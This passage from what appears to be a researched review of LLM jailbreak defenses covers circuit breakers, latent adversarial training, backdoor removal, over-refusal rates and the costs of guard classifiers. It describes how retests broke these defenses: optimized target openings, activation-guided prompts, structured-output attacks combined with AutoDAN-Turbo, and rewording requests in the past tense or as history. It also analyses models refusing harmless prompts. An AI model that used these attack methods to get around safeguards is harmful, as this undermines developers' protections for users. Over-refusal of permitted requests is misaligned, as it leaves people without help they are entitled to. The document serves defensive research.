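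The published version of the paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2024, keeps the original figures. In it, Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat for language models. That is fair about the risk to a closed chatbot, but they also used the attack to represent the worst case. Its low success rate was part of their evidence that the defense would stop attacks nobody had yet invented, and the retest removed that evidence.

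Another team tested the rerouted Llama-3 for over-refusal on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. The original model refused 4% of them and the rerouted model refused 38.5%. This seems hard to reconcile with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported on WildChat, so the team repeated that test on 200 requests and found a similar small rise, from 5.5% to 9%.

The results differ because the prompts are different. Few WildChat requests come near a dangerous subject. Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of them in the repeat test, but many of those refusals concerned copyrighted characters or were really requests for clarification. On OR-Bench, Opus refused only 9%. Although the rerouted model looked cautious but reasonable compared with Opus on WildChat, it refused about four times as often as Opus on prompts near the boundary.

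The rerouted model seemed to respond to alarming words more than to the request as a whole. For example, it refused to help someone struggling to breathe with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". One reader of the results questioned whether this was a flaw, since refusing suspicious-sounding requests seemed acceptable. The testers replied that the easiest way to make a model resist attacks is to make it refuse more readily in general, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may just reflect a lower threshold for refusal. They still thought the method was a major step forward.

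The same team also attacked the rerouted model with GCG-style optimization. Optimizing for the usual agreeable opening to the model's reply failed, but a different opening worked on the fourth attempt. A critic pointed out that the team had chosen and tested this opening on the same single example, which gave little evidence of how much extra work the defense would cause attackers in general. The team's other attack chose the words of a prompt by comparing the model's internal activations with those of a version trained to comply. It broke the defense easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent. Unlike the embedding attack, it produced an ordinary text prompt.

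### The claim that the defense does not depend on the attack

Zou and colleagues called their method "attack-agnostic". They reasoned that a model must internally represent a harmful answer to write it, and that this representation is the same whichever attack led to it. If so, a defender needs to cover only the harmful outputs, not every prompt that could elicit them.

The training doesn't depend on particular attacks. The circuit breaker set contains no GCG suffixes or PAIR prompts, yet rerouting reduced the success of both, and of attacks that used altered images.

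Rerouting protected better against some attacks than others, which doesn't fit the stronger claim that the protection is the same for every attack. On Mistral, it eliminated AutoDAN's successes but cut PAIR's by only about two thirds. On Llama-3, it cut GCG's success rate by 94% and PAIR's by 60%. One reason to expect such differences is that a language model's activation at each token depends on all the text before it, including the attack, so the same harmful sentence can produce different activations after different prompts. Only testing can show whether training on one set of activations also works for the others.

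*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) gives a more specific counterexample. It studies attacks that misuse structured output, a feature that forces a model's answer into a format chosen by the customer. The team tested the rerouted Llama-3 on 50 requests and judged rerouting a meaningful defense on its own because it weakened these attacks without noticeable harm to ordinary use. In one case, though, the attack's success rate fell only from 24% to 14%, a difference of five requests. Combining the format restriction with a scenario written by AutoDAN-Turbo got around the defense. According to the team, the scenario prevents the harmful representation from forming at first, and the format then commits the model to harmful content step by step.

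The defense also depends on which harms its training data covers. Zou and colleagues split the data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was most robust on the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, improved robustness on other categories more than training on cybercrime alone. A developer would therefore have to decide in advance what the model should never write, much as the builder of a guard classifier does.

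Representation rerouting generalizes unusually well to attacks that weren't designed to defeat it, but in the early retests it did much worse against attackers who adapted to it.

### Whether any developer used it

Among developers, xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closest to stating that it had adopted circuit breakers. On February 10, 2025, it published a draft risk management framework that listed them among its safeguards against malicious use and cited the paper by Zou and colleagues in a footnote (xAI, 2025). The draft described the technique as using representation engineering to interrupt the representations behind hazardous outputs. It also relied on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that several of the same researchers helped create, so xAI was evidently following their work.

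However, the draft described its list as examples of safeguards that "we may potentially utilize", and it applied only to models whose development had not begun. xAI kept circuit breakers in a second draft ten days later. By August, xAI had finalized its 2025 framework, which dropped circuit breakers and listed only safety training, system prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs. Circuit breakers were also absent from xAI's December 2025 update and from the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30.

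xAI's drafts listed circuit breakers, refusal training and filters as options. The later versions list safeguards that xAI continues "to design and deploy", and they include refusal training and filters but not circuit breakers. xAI most likely considered the method and did not deploy it. This is not certain, because the later versions also mention unspecified new training methods for resisting attacks.

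Anthropic's January 2026 paper on its production classifiers lists circuit breakers as related work, but that doesn't show that the company trained Claude with them. Zou and colleagues also tested activation probes as an alternative to rerouting, and a developer could have adopted probes without rerouting.

Outside researchers have not had access to a frontier model whose developer says it uses circuit breakers. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* used the small Llama-3 model because no leading commercial model with the defense was available to test. Cygnet was available to the public, but Gray Swan built it on Meta's open weights, so it shows only that a startup could serve a model with circuit breakers, not that a frontier developer did.

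## Latent adversarial training, 2024 to 2026

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to refuse while the trainer tampers with its activations. Circuit breakers also work on the activations, but they disrupt the harmful ones. LAT adapts adversarial training, a standard defense for image classifiers in which a developer attacks a model during training and teaches it to withstand the attacks. Outside groups took up LAT in 2024, partly because attacking a language model with text is very slow.

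### Adversarial training and the cost of searching through text

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The trainer searches for a change to the input that makes the model behave badly, then adjusts the model to behave well on the changed input. The next search has to beat the adjusted model. In symbols, the trainer solves

min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(M_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where M_θ is the model with parameters θ, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the output it should produce, δᵢ is the change to the input, and L is a loss that grows as the model's output departs from yᵢ. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

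Attacks on image models are quick to compute because a pixel can be changed slightly, and the gradient shows whether making it brighter or darker helps the attack. Text is discrete, with no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the search has to try replacing whole tokens. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), GCG needs about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU to produce a single attack on a seven-billion-parameter model.

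Mazeika and colleagues reduced this computation with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually instead of starting afresh. In each round, the trainer draws eight prompts, runs five steps of GCG on each, and updates the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Ordinary conversations in the training data preserve the model's usefulness. Even with the pool, 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

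GCG succeeded against the resulting model, a version of Mistral-7B, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. Zou and colleagues compared this GCG-trained model with circuit breakers.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that the model refused the command "Tell me a story" but complied when they phrased it as a polite question. It also complied with harmful requests when they were polite. The harmful training prompts were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands, which its trainers did not intend. Common benchmarks can miss this because they often leave out the chat formatting that surrounds a real user's message.

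### Attacks on the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search by using an embedding attack, like the one Zou and colleagues tried on circuit breakers. Embeddings vary continuously, so gradient steps work on them much as they do on pixels. The training shifts each token's embedding within a small limit, taking ten steps towards a specific harmful answer, and then teaches the model to refuse despite the shift. One version, CAT, adds ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. Another, CAPO, uses preference training that discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior.

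"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports that one R2D2 attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, while one of its own attacks takes 20. A single training update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new methods. The reported reduction in computation over a whole training run is at least 299 times, which matches the paper's total for CAPO. The total for CAT is even lower, but it is probably a mistake, because CAT ran more than twice as many rounds with the same batch size and number of attack steps. Counting CAT's passes the same way as CAPO's gives a reduction of about 140 times.

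Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. CAT worked less well on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, where PAIR still had a high success rate. None of the attacks they ran succeeded against Phi-3-mini after CAPO. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, and zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

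### How latent adversarial training works

LAT makes the same kind of change deeper in the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, expected later layers to represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so that a search there might trigger a failure that would be hard to find through prompts. They split the model into two parts at a chosen layer and solved

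min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the model up to that layer, f(xᵢ) is the activations it computes for the prompt xᵢ, and g is the rest of the model, which turns activations into output. The disturbance δᵢ is added to the activations, and ε limits its size. As before, yᵢ is the desired answer, L is the loss, and θ contains the parameters of f and g.

This version is untargeted, meaning the search makes the desired answer less likely without aiming for any particular alternative. The trainer needs no examples of the failure, which suited Casper and colleagues because they wanted to protect against unforeseen failures. They tested the method on image classifiers and on text models as large as Llama-2-7B, but did not test it against jailbreaks.

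In July 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version. Casper was an author of both papers. In targeted LAT, the search aims for a specific harmful answer ỹᵢ:

min_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

CAT and CAPO are also targeted, but they perturb only the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit on perturbation size, and only at the prompt's token positions.

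Suppose the training set contains a request for instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen, paired with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The model starts by giving the refusal a probability of 0.98 and the harmful answer 0.01. (Whole answers have much smaller probabilities in practice, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

The search now adjusts δ by gradient steps to make the harmful answer ỹ more likely and the refusal y less likely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, takes 16 steps and caps the length of δ at 6. If a step made δ 8 units long, the search would shrink it by a quarter, back to 6. Suppose the refusal ends with a probability of 0.20 and the harmful answer with 0.70.

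The trainer then holds δ fixed and updates the model to minimize

L_defense = −log p(y | x, δ) − log(1 − p(ỹ | x, δ))

With the disturbance, this loss is −log 0.20 − log 0.30 ≈ 2.8. Without it, the model already refuses and the loss would be about 0.03, so ordinary refusal training would barely change the model on this example. LAT trains on the much larger loss under the disturbance. If the update raises the probability of the refusal to 0.90 and lowers that of the harmful answer to 0.05 under the same disturbance, the loss falls to about 0.16. The trainer also adds a loss on ordinary conversations, with no disturbance, to keep the model useful. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* makes four updates before searching for a new disturbance. The disturbances are used only in training, so the finished model needs no more computation to run than before.

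### Results on Llama-2 and Llama-3

Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted LAT with refusal training and attacks on embeddings, and compared this with other training methods on the same models. The table lists attack success rates in percent, then the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. AutoPrompt is an older token-search attack. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying and, in this test, a GCG suffix. Compute is the number of passes through the model during training, relative to plain refusal training.

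| Model and training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 | – |
| + refusal training | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 45.6 | 1 |
| + R2D2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 | 6,558 |
| + embedding attacks | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 9 |
| + embedding attacks and LAT | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 9 |
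| Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 | – |
| + refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 | 1 |
| + embedding attacks and untargeted LAT | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 9 |
| + embedding attacks and targeted LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 9 |

The combination with targeted LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, with about 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times less GPU time. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on this work, Casper said the method used 35 to 750 times less computation, depending on the measure.

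On Llama-2, most of the improvement over refusal training came from the embedding attacks. Adding LAT lowered attack success rates only slightly, by about as much as they varied between training runs. LAT's effect was larger when measured with HarmBench's classifier, where adding it cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. The choice of judge mattered even more for Llama-3. PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time on the original model according to the judge in the table, and 54.0% according to HarmBench's classifier. The two judges broadly agreed on which kinds of training worked best, but the absolute rates are very uncertain.

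Targeted LAT protected Llama-3 against prefilling much better than untargeted LAT did. An untargeted disturbance can make a refusal unlikely just by turning the output into nonsense, and training against nonsense presumably does less to prevent a harmful answer. But targeted LAT reduced capability more, lowering Llama-3's MMLU score by 2.5 points. Llama-2 lost one point on MMLU, but its instruction-following score fell from 0.633 to 0.586 on a scale of 0 to 1. The trained Llama-3 rarely over-refused, complying with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

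### Does the protection carry over to real prompts?

LAT relies on the assumption that a model trained to withstand disturbed activations will also withstand prompts it has never seen. Casper and colleagues said they were not defending against attackers who can access a model's activations.

There is a reasonable argument that latent adversarial training can protect against new jailbreaks. A prompt can affect a model's answer only through the activations it produces. If a model behaved well under every disturbance smaller than ε to its activations on the training prompts, it would also behave well on any new prompt whose activations fell within ε of a training prompt's, however the new prompt worked. But training tries only the disturbances that a short search finds, so it doesn't guarantee good behavior under the rest. A jailbreak's activations may also lie well outside the limit. For example,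 a story about a chemist differs in wording and length from a plain request for a synthesis, and there is no obvious reason for their activations to be close. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that some of the disturbances used in training correspond to no text.

The experiments partly support the assumption. Of the methods in the table, only R2D2 trained on optimized suffixes, yet the models trained on disturbances resisted GCG far better than the original models did. To check whether fine-tuning alone could explain such gains, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but without attacks, and its robustness did not improve. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to GCG, but this result apparently comes from only four versions of one small model. Its p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation of this size gives with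 four data points.

A harder test is the backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through tampered training data that switches a model to harmful behavior. The trigger can be any string, so a defender who doesn't know it can't put it in the training prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues took five versions of a model with different backdoors and scored their answers with a separate model that rates safety. With the trigger present, the average score was −9.3. Ordinary preference training raised it to −6.3, and preference training with LAT raised it to 1.9, without using the trigger. This is good evidence that protection can extend to unfamiliar inputs, although the defenders knew roughly what kind of harmful output to train against.

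The untargeted version had more mixed results at removing backdoors. Casper and colleagues planted the same triggers in Llama-2 in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did in one experiment and worse in the other. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the backdoors, as did training with random disturbances.

Sheshadri and colleagues also hoped that LAT would remove the mechanisms behind harmful behavior, which ordinary fine-tuning tends only to suppress. To test this, they used LAT to strengthen two methods for erasing hazardous knowledge, then retrained the models on two examples of the erased material. Retraining restored an average of 59.9% of the lost performance with LAT and 74.7% without it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained in the models.

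The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from ordinary rewording. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their Llama-3 model by hand and found that they could get around its training by presenting a harmful request as a question about history. In February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues reported in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to prompts rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language. Two of these researchers, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, had helped invent the method they were criticizing through their work on CAT and CAPO.

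Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to the training prompts. The search may find strong disturbances around each prompt, but if no prompt resembles a request in the past tense, the model never learns to refuse such requests. Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model to generate a wider variety of likely prompts and answers, then attacks their embeddings. They report substantially better robustness than with earlier methods.

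Other follow-up work also tries to widen the range of attacks used in training. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on embeddings with attacks in real text and reports that training on either kind alone generalizes less well. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the disturbances in existing LAT produce too narrow a range of bad behavior, and proposes searching for disturbances without targeting a fixed harmful answer. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims instead to reduce the compute LAT needs by updating only a small part of the model.

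These papers all present improvements to the method, which gives the researchers some reason to emphasize the weaknesses of earlier versions. Still, the results agree with the tests from 2024. Training on disturbed activations gives considerable protection against optimized suffixes, even though the model never sees one during training. It is less reliable against fluent prompts that put the request in a different form, and defending against those seems to require more varied training text.

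### Influence and use by developers

Researchers have cited the paper by Sheshadri and colleagues 114 times, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers where much of the work on targeted LAT took place. The team released its code and trained models, so other groups can use LAT as a baseline without repeating the training.

Frontier developers know about the method. Ethan Perez of Anthropic co-wrote the targeted paper, and the backdoor experiments responded to Anthropic's finding earlier in 2024 that safety training failed to remove a backdoor from a model. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 describes LAT as a more general method for making models robust. This shows interest in the research, but not that Google trained Gemini this way.

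No frontier developer is publicly known to have used LAT, or training on disturbed embeddings, for a released model. In the closest documented case, Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections, which is adversarial training with attacks written as text.

Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since refusal training uses a small part of the compute needed to build a model and LAT multiplies only that part. LAT's large compute savings over R2D2 may also matter less to a frontier developer than to a university. A developer can generate fluent attacks with another language model, as PAIR does. This takes far less compute than GCG, and the attacks resemble what real attackers send.

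Tuning is a more serious difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the dataset, which layers were disturbed and by how much, and that training could become unstable. All their models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so a frontier developer would have to find new settings for a much larger model, with no published evidence that the effort would be worthwhile.

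## Inference cost, latency and over-refusal as barriers to adoption

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training add no work after training. Most other defenses run an extra step on every request, and nearly all requests come from people who aren't attempting a jailbreak. A company considering such a defense has to weigh the extra computation, the time users spend waiting, and the harmless requests that the defense blocks.

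### Extra computation

SmoothLLM has the most obvious computational overhead, since with ten copies of each prompt the model generates ten answers instead of one. Robey and colleagues justified the extra computation by comparing it with the attacker's. GCG needs about 256,000 queries, or roughly 90 minutes on a high-end GPU, to find one suffix, while the defense takes about four seconds. But the defender must generate the extra answers for every request, not only for attacks. At nine extra answers per request, the defender matches the attacker's 256,000 queries after about 28,000 requests, which is very little traffic for a popular chatbot.

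The time users wait understates the extra computation. On Vicuna, Robey and colleagues measured about 3.6 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. The increase was small presumably because the GPU processed the copies together. On a busy server, the extra copies would take up capacity that other users need. The timings also start at two copies, so they don't show how much the defense slows an ordinary answer.

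The computation a guard classifier needs depends on its own size, not the size of the model it protects. As a rough guide, a guard with seven billion parameters that reads everything an eight-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds nearly 90% to the computation. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it adds about 10%. Luo and Han timed their largest recommended combination of guards, which has 43 billion parameters, with a model of eight billion. Guards should therefore add a much smaller share of computation for a frontier developer than they do in most academic tests. Smoothing doesn't have this advantage, because generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, whatever the size of the model.

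Erase-and-check runs a small filter many times, on shortened copies of a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* offers three faster versions. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, which takes 0.03 seconds, and another chooses which tokens to delete in nine steps, which takes 0.06 seconds. Both caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. The third uses the filter's gradients to choose the deletions. But none of the three keeps the certificate, which was the main reason to prefer erase-and-check to an ordinary filter.

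Defenses that change a model's weights require extra computation during training rather than inference. Luo and Han left these defenses out of their comparison because they need access to the weights and a lot of computation, which most companies building on someone else's model don't have. A frontier developer has both, but would have to repeat the work for every new model. The training can be short, as it was for circuit breakers on small models, but checking that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities probably takes longer.

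### Delay and streaming

Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the words as the model generates them. A check on the prompt slightly delays the first word but doesn't slow the words after it. SmoothLLM can't stream, because it chooses which answer to return only after judging and counting all of them. A developer could shorten the wait by voting on only the first sentence of each answer, but the vote would miss answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later.

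A guard that reads the finished answer causes the same problem even when there is only one answer. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated three ways of checking answers with a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per call. The average answer had 160 tokens, which they split into 16 chunks. Checking once at the end added 36 milliseconds, while pausing to check after every chunk added 576 milliseconds. Their own method checks each chunk while the model writes the next. It added 36 milliseconds when the model wrote up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model sometimes had to wait for the guard, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

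These totals don't show the difference users would notice most, which is the wait before the first words appear. At 40 tokens per second, a 160-token answer takes four seconds to generate. If the service withholds the answer until a final check, the user sees nothing for just over four seconds. Checking each chunk instead lets the first words appear after about 0.3 seconds, although both methods add the same 36 milliseconds of processing. For a 2,000-token answer, the wait for a final check would be 50 seconds.

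A guard that checks every token during generation must be at least as fast as the model, which is easier when the model is slow. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports an average of 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama-3-8B and 99.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version. On similar hardware, a guard that needs 36 milliseconds per token could check every token from the larger model but would be too slow for the smaller one.

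Repeated checks also use more computation, even when they cause no visible delay. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that an ordinary guard has to reread the answer at each step. Over 16 chunks of ten tokens, it would read 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens instead of 160. The paper proposes a monitor that reads only the newest token each time.

Partial answers are also harder to judge. On a test set built by Yu and colleagues, WildGuard classified complete answers well but wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers at least once when checking them chunk by chunk. SentGuard, which they trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across five test sets and caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks. Many of the safe answers in these sets are replies to prompts that look dangerous, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations should be lower.

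The table lists the published overheads. The perplexity filter's entry comes from *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares 13 guardrail setups. The delays come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Defense | Extra work per request | Published delay | When the user sees the first words |
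|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | One pass of a scoring model over the prompt | Negligible (Wang and colleagues) | After the prompt check |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | Nine more answers and a vote | 4.2 to 4.4 s, including the answer (Robey and colleagues) | After the vote |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 21 filter calls | 0.03 to 0.06 s for two versions without a certificate (*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*) | After the prompt check |
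| Prompt Guard and WildGuard | One pass of each over the prompt | −0.02 s (Luo and Han) | After the prompt check |
| Two guards on the prompt, two on the answer | One pass of each | 0.48 s (Luo and Han) | After the full answer |
| SentGuard | 16 calls for a 160-token answer | 0.04 s (Yu and colleagues) | After the first chunk |
| Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training | None, but each model needs retraining | None by design | Immediately |

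The negative delay may be noise. It may also come from over-refusal, since Luo and Han compared average response times, and prompts that a guard blocks get very quick responses.

Guards that write out their reasoning before deciding are much slower. Luo and Han's most protective combination, which includes such a guard, added 2.16 seconds. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured delays of up to 8.6 seconds when a large general model reasoned about each case, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 seconds for two dedicated detectors.

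### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest is the usual test for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, according to *TERM* (2026), and *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that each type has an unsafe counterpart. A filter that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both alike, while one that evaluates the whole request should pass the harmless prompt and block the unsafe one. OR-Bench applies the same idea with 80,000 prompts. WildChat's real conversations, by contrast, rarely involve dangerous subjects.

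Refusal rates also depend on what researchers count as a refusal. *DoubtProbe* (2026) doesn't count a cautious answer that still gives the user useful information. Counting such answers as refusals would produce higher rates.

A defense that rarely refuses ordinary prompts can still refuse many borderline ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses that add protective wording to the prompt, using diffusion language models, which refine an answer as a whole instead of writing it one token at a time. Both defenses averaged refusal rates below 1% on reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On the borderline prompts in XSTest, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points from the undefended model's 12%. Circuit breakers showed a similar gap between the ordinary prompts in WildChat and the borderline ones in OR-Bench.

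Neither kind of test gives the rate on a real service. If a share b of traffic is borderline, the overall rate is

r = b r_b + (1 − b) r_o

where r_b and r_o are the refusal rates on borderline and ordinary requests. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of borderline requests and 0.1% of the rest. If 1% of traffic is borderline, it blocks about 0.3% of all requests. If only 0.1% is borderline, it blocks about 0.12%. A developer can estimate b from its own logs, but outside groups usually can't.

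Tests made of borderline prompts can also make a defense look better than it is. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the perplexity filter had the lowest false-alarm rate on OR-Bench, presumably because the prompts are fluent even though their subjects are alarming. But in the 2023 tests, such filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. A test built around alarming subjects contains few of the formulas and odd formats that trigger these filters.

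The highest over-refusal rate that Wang and colleagues measured was 22.1%, for a version of SelfDefend on OR-Bench. SelfDefend has a second language model screen the prompt while the first one answers. Gradient Cuff, a detector that uses gradients to look for signs of a jailbreak, had a rate of 8.3% on AlpacaEval. That is more worrying for a deployer, because AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions.

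WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also read the answer. The answer can clarify what the prompt meant, for example by showing that a question about "killing" a program is about closing frozen software. But the service has to let the model write the answer before running this more accurate check, so reducing over-refusal this way brings back the problem with streaming.

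These test sets are too small to confirm that a filter blocks harmless prompts as rarely as a large service needs. If a filter blocks none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, its true block rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests with none blocked.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

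Small error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If a share π of requests is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones, the number of harmless blocks for each harmful request is

f (1 − π) / π

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a filter that catches 95% of them stops 95. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, the filter also blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, or 38 for each of the 100 harmful ones. At 0.05%, it blocks about 500, or five for each harmful one. Anthropic has reported false-alarm rates of about this size for successive versions of its production classifiers.

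At Gradient Cuff's false-alarm rate of 8.3%, a filter would block 83,000 harmless requests out of the same million, or 830 for every harmful request. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would stop only five more of the 100 harmful requests. For a filter that already catches most attacks, reducing false alarms therefore helps users far more than catching the last few attacks.

The one-in-10,000 rate is illustrative, and the results depend heavily on it. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the 38 becomes 380 and the five becomes 50.

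One way to reduce false alarms is to check flagged requests again instead of blocking them, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* suggested for perplexity filters. If the first filter flags 6.3% of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks 5% of those, the combined rate is about 0.3%. A slow, expensive second filter can be practical because it checks few requests. But the two filters will probably flag some of the same harmless requests for the same reasons, which would raise the combined rate. The second filter also can't catch an attack that the first missed.

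### Whether dangerous subjects justify the cost

Developers treat lost usefulness as a reason to reject a defense, as Google DeepMind's researchers made clear in their work on prompt injections. They were speaking generally and did not describe a jailbreak defense that Google had dropped for that reason.

Some harms are serious enough to justify many false alarms. In the example with a rate of 0.38%, the filter blocks 40 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is justified if stopping the harmful request matters more than avoiding 40 mistaken refusals, which could easily be true for help with a biological weapon but probably not for a rude poem.

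This argument has two difficulties. First, the worst requests are probably also the rarest. If only one request in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, a 0.38% rate means about 3,800 harmless requests are blocked for each such attempt. Second, blocking a request doesn't always prevent the harm, because the person may rephrase it or turn to an open-weight model with no filter. Still, even a small chance of preventing a harm that could kill thousands of people could outweigh several thousand refusals.

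A developer can also limit the defense to dangerous subjects, which would not affect most users and would make slow checks more practical. If 2% of requests concern biology and the service delays only those answers by four seconds to check them, the average delay over all requests is 0.08 seconds.

The false alarms would all fall on the users who do ask about biology, though. If that 2% of traffic accounted for every false alarm in a 0.38% overall rate, the filter would block 19% of harmless biology requests. At an overall rate of 0.05%, it would block 2.5%. Many of these users would be students, doctors and researchers, who have some of the best reasons to use the model. A service can therefore be nearly useless to one profession despite a low average rate, and the developer would need to report the rate for each subject separately to reveal this.

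Limiting a defense to certain subjects also requires a detector that recognizes them. An attacker who disguises a question about pathogens as one about cooking could avoid the expensive check. The detector therefore has to resist jailbreaks itself and run on all traffic.

Deployers can also apply stricter checks to particular users. Luo and Han cite an Anthropic help page on stronger filters for accounts with repeated policy violations. They see a problem for researchers, since a tester's account may gradually face stricter filters than an ordinary one. This approach spares harmless users most of the burden of these checks, but it doesn't help against an attacker who succeeds on the first few tries or opens a new account.

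## Startups that carried academic defenses to market, 2024 to 2026

Most companies that build on a closed model can't retrain it, and few have the staff to train their own guard classifier. Since 2024, several companies with academic founders have offered to sell them protection, giving published defenses a possible route to users that didn't depend on frontier developers. Gray Swan is the best-documented case, because its founders helped invent both GCG and circuit breakers. By 2026, however, its main products were a filter and a testing service.

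### From Cygnet to Cygnal

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. The Bosnian edition of a 2026 Forbes profile, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, traces the idea for the company to the founders' discovery of GCG. In July 2024, Gray Swan's *Systems online* announced its first two products, Shade, which repeatedly tested a customer's AI system for weaknesses, and Cygnet, the hardened version of Llama-3 that had done well in the circuit-breaker paper.

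Gray Swan called Cygnet "an illustration". Anyone could try it for free or pay by the token for bulk use, and Gray Swan invited companies that wanted the same resilience in their own models to contact it. So in 2024 a customer could, at least in principle, buy the circuit-breaker method.

Cygnet was missing from Gray Swan's product list by May 2026, when the company announced a $40 million funding round. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes a platform with three parts: Shade, the Cygnal filter, and the Arena, where people compete to attack models. Cygnal has little in common with Cygnet despite the similar name. According to Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, it is a guard classifier that checks every prompt, answer and call to a software tool. It is sold as a service, which a bank, for example, can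 put in front of a closed model.

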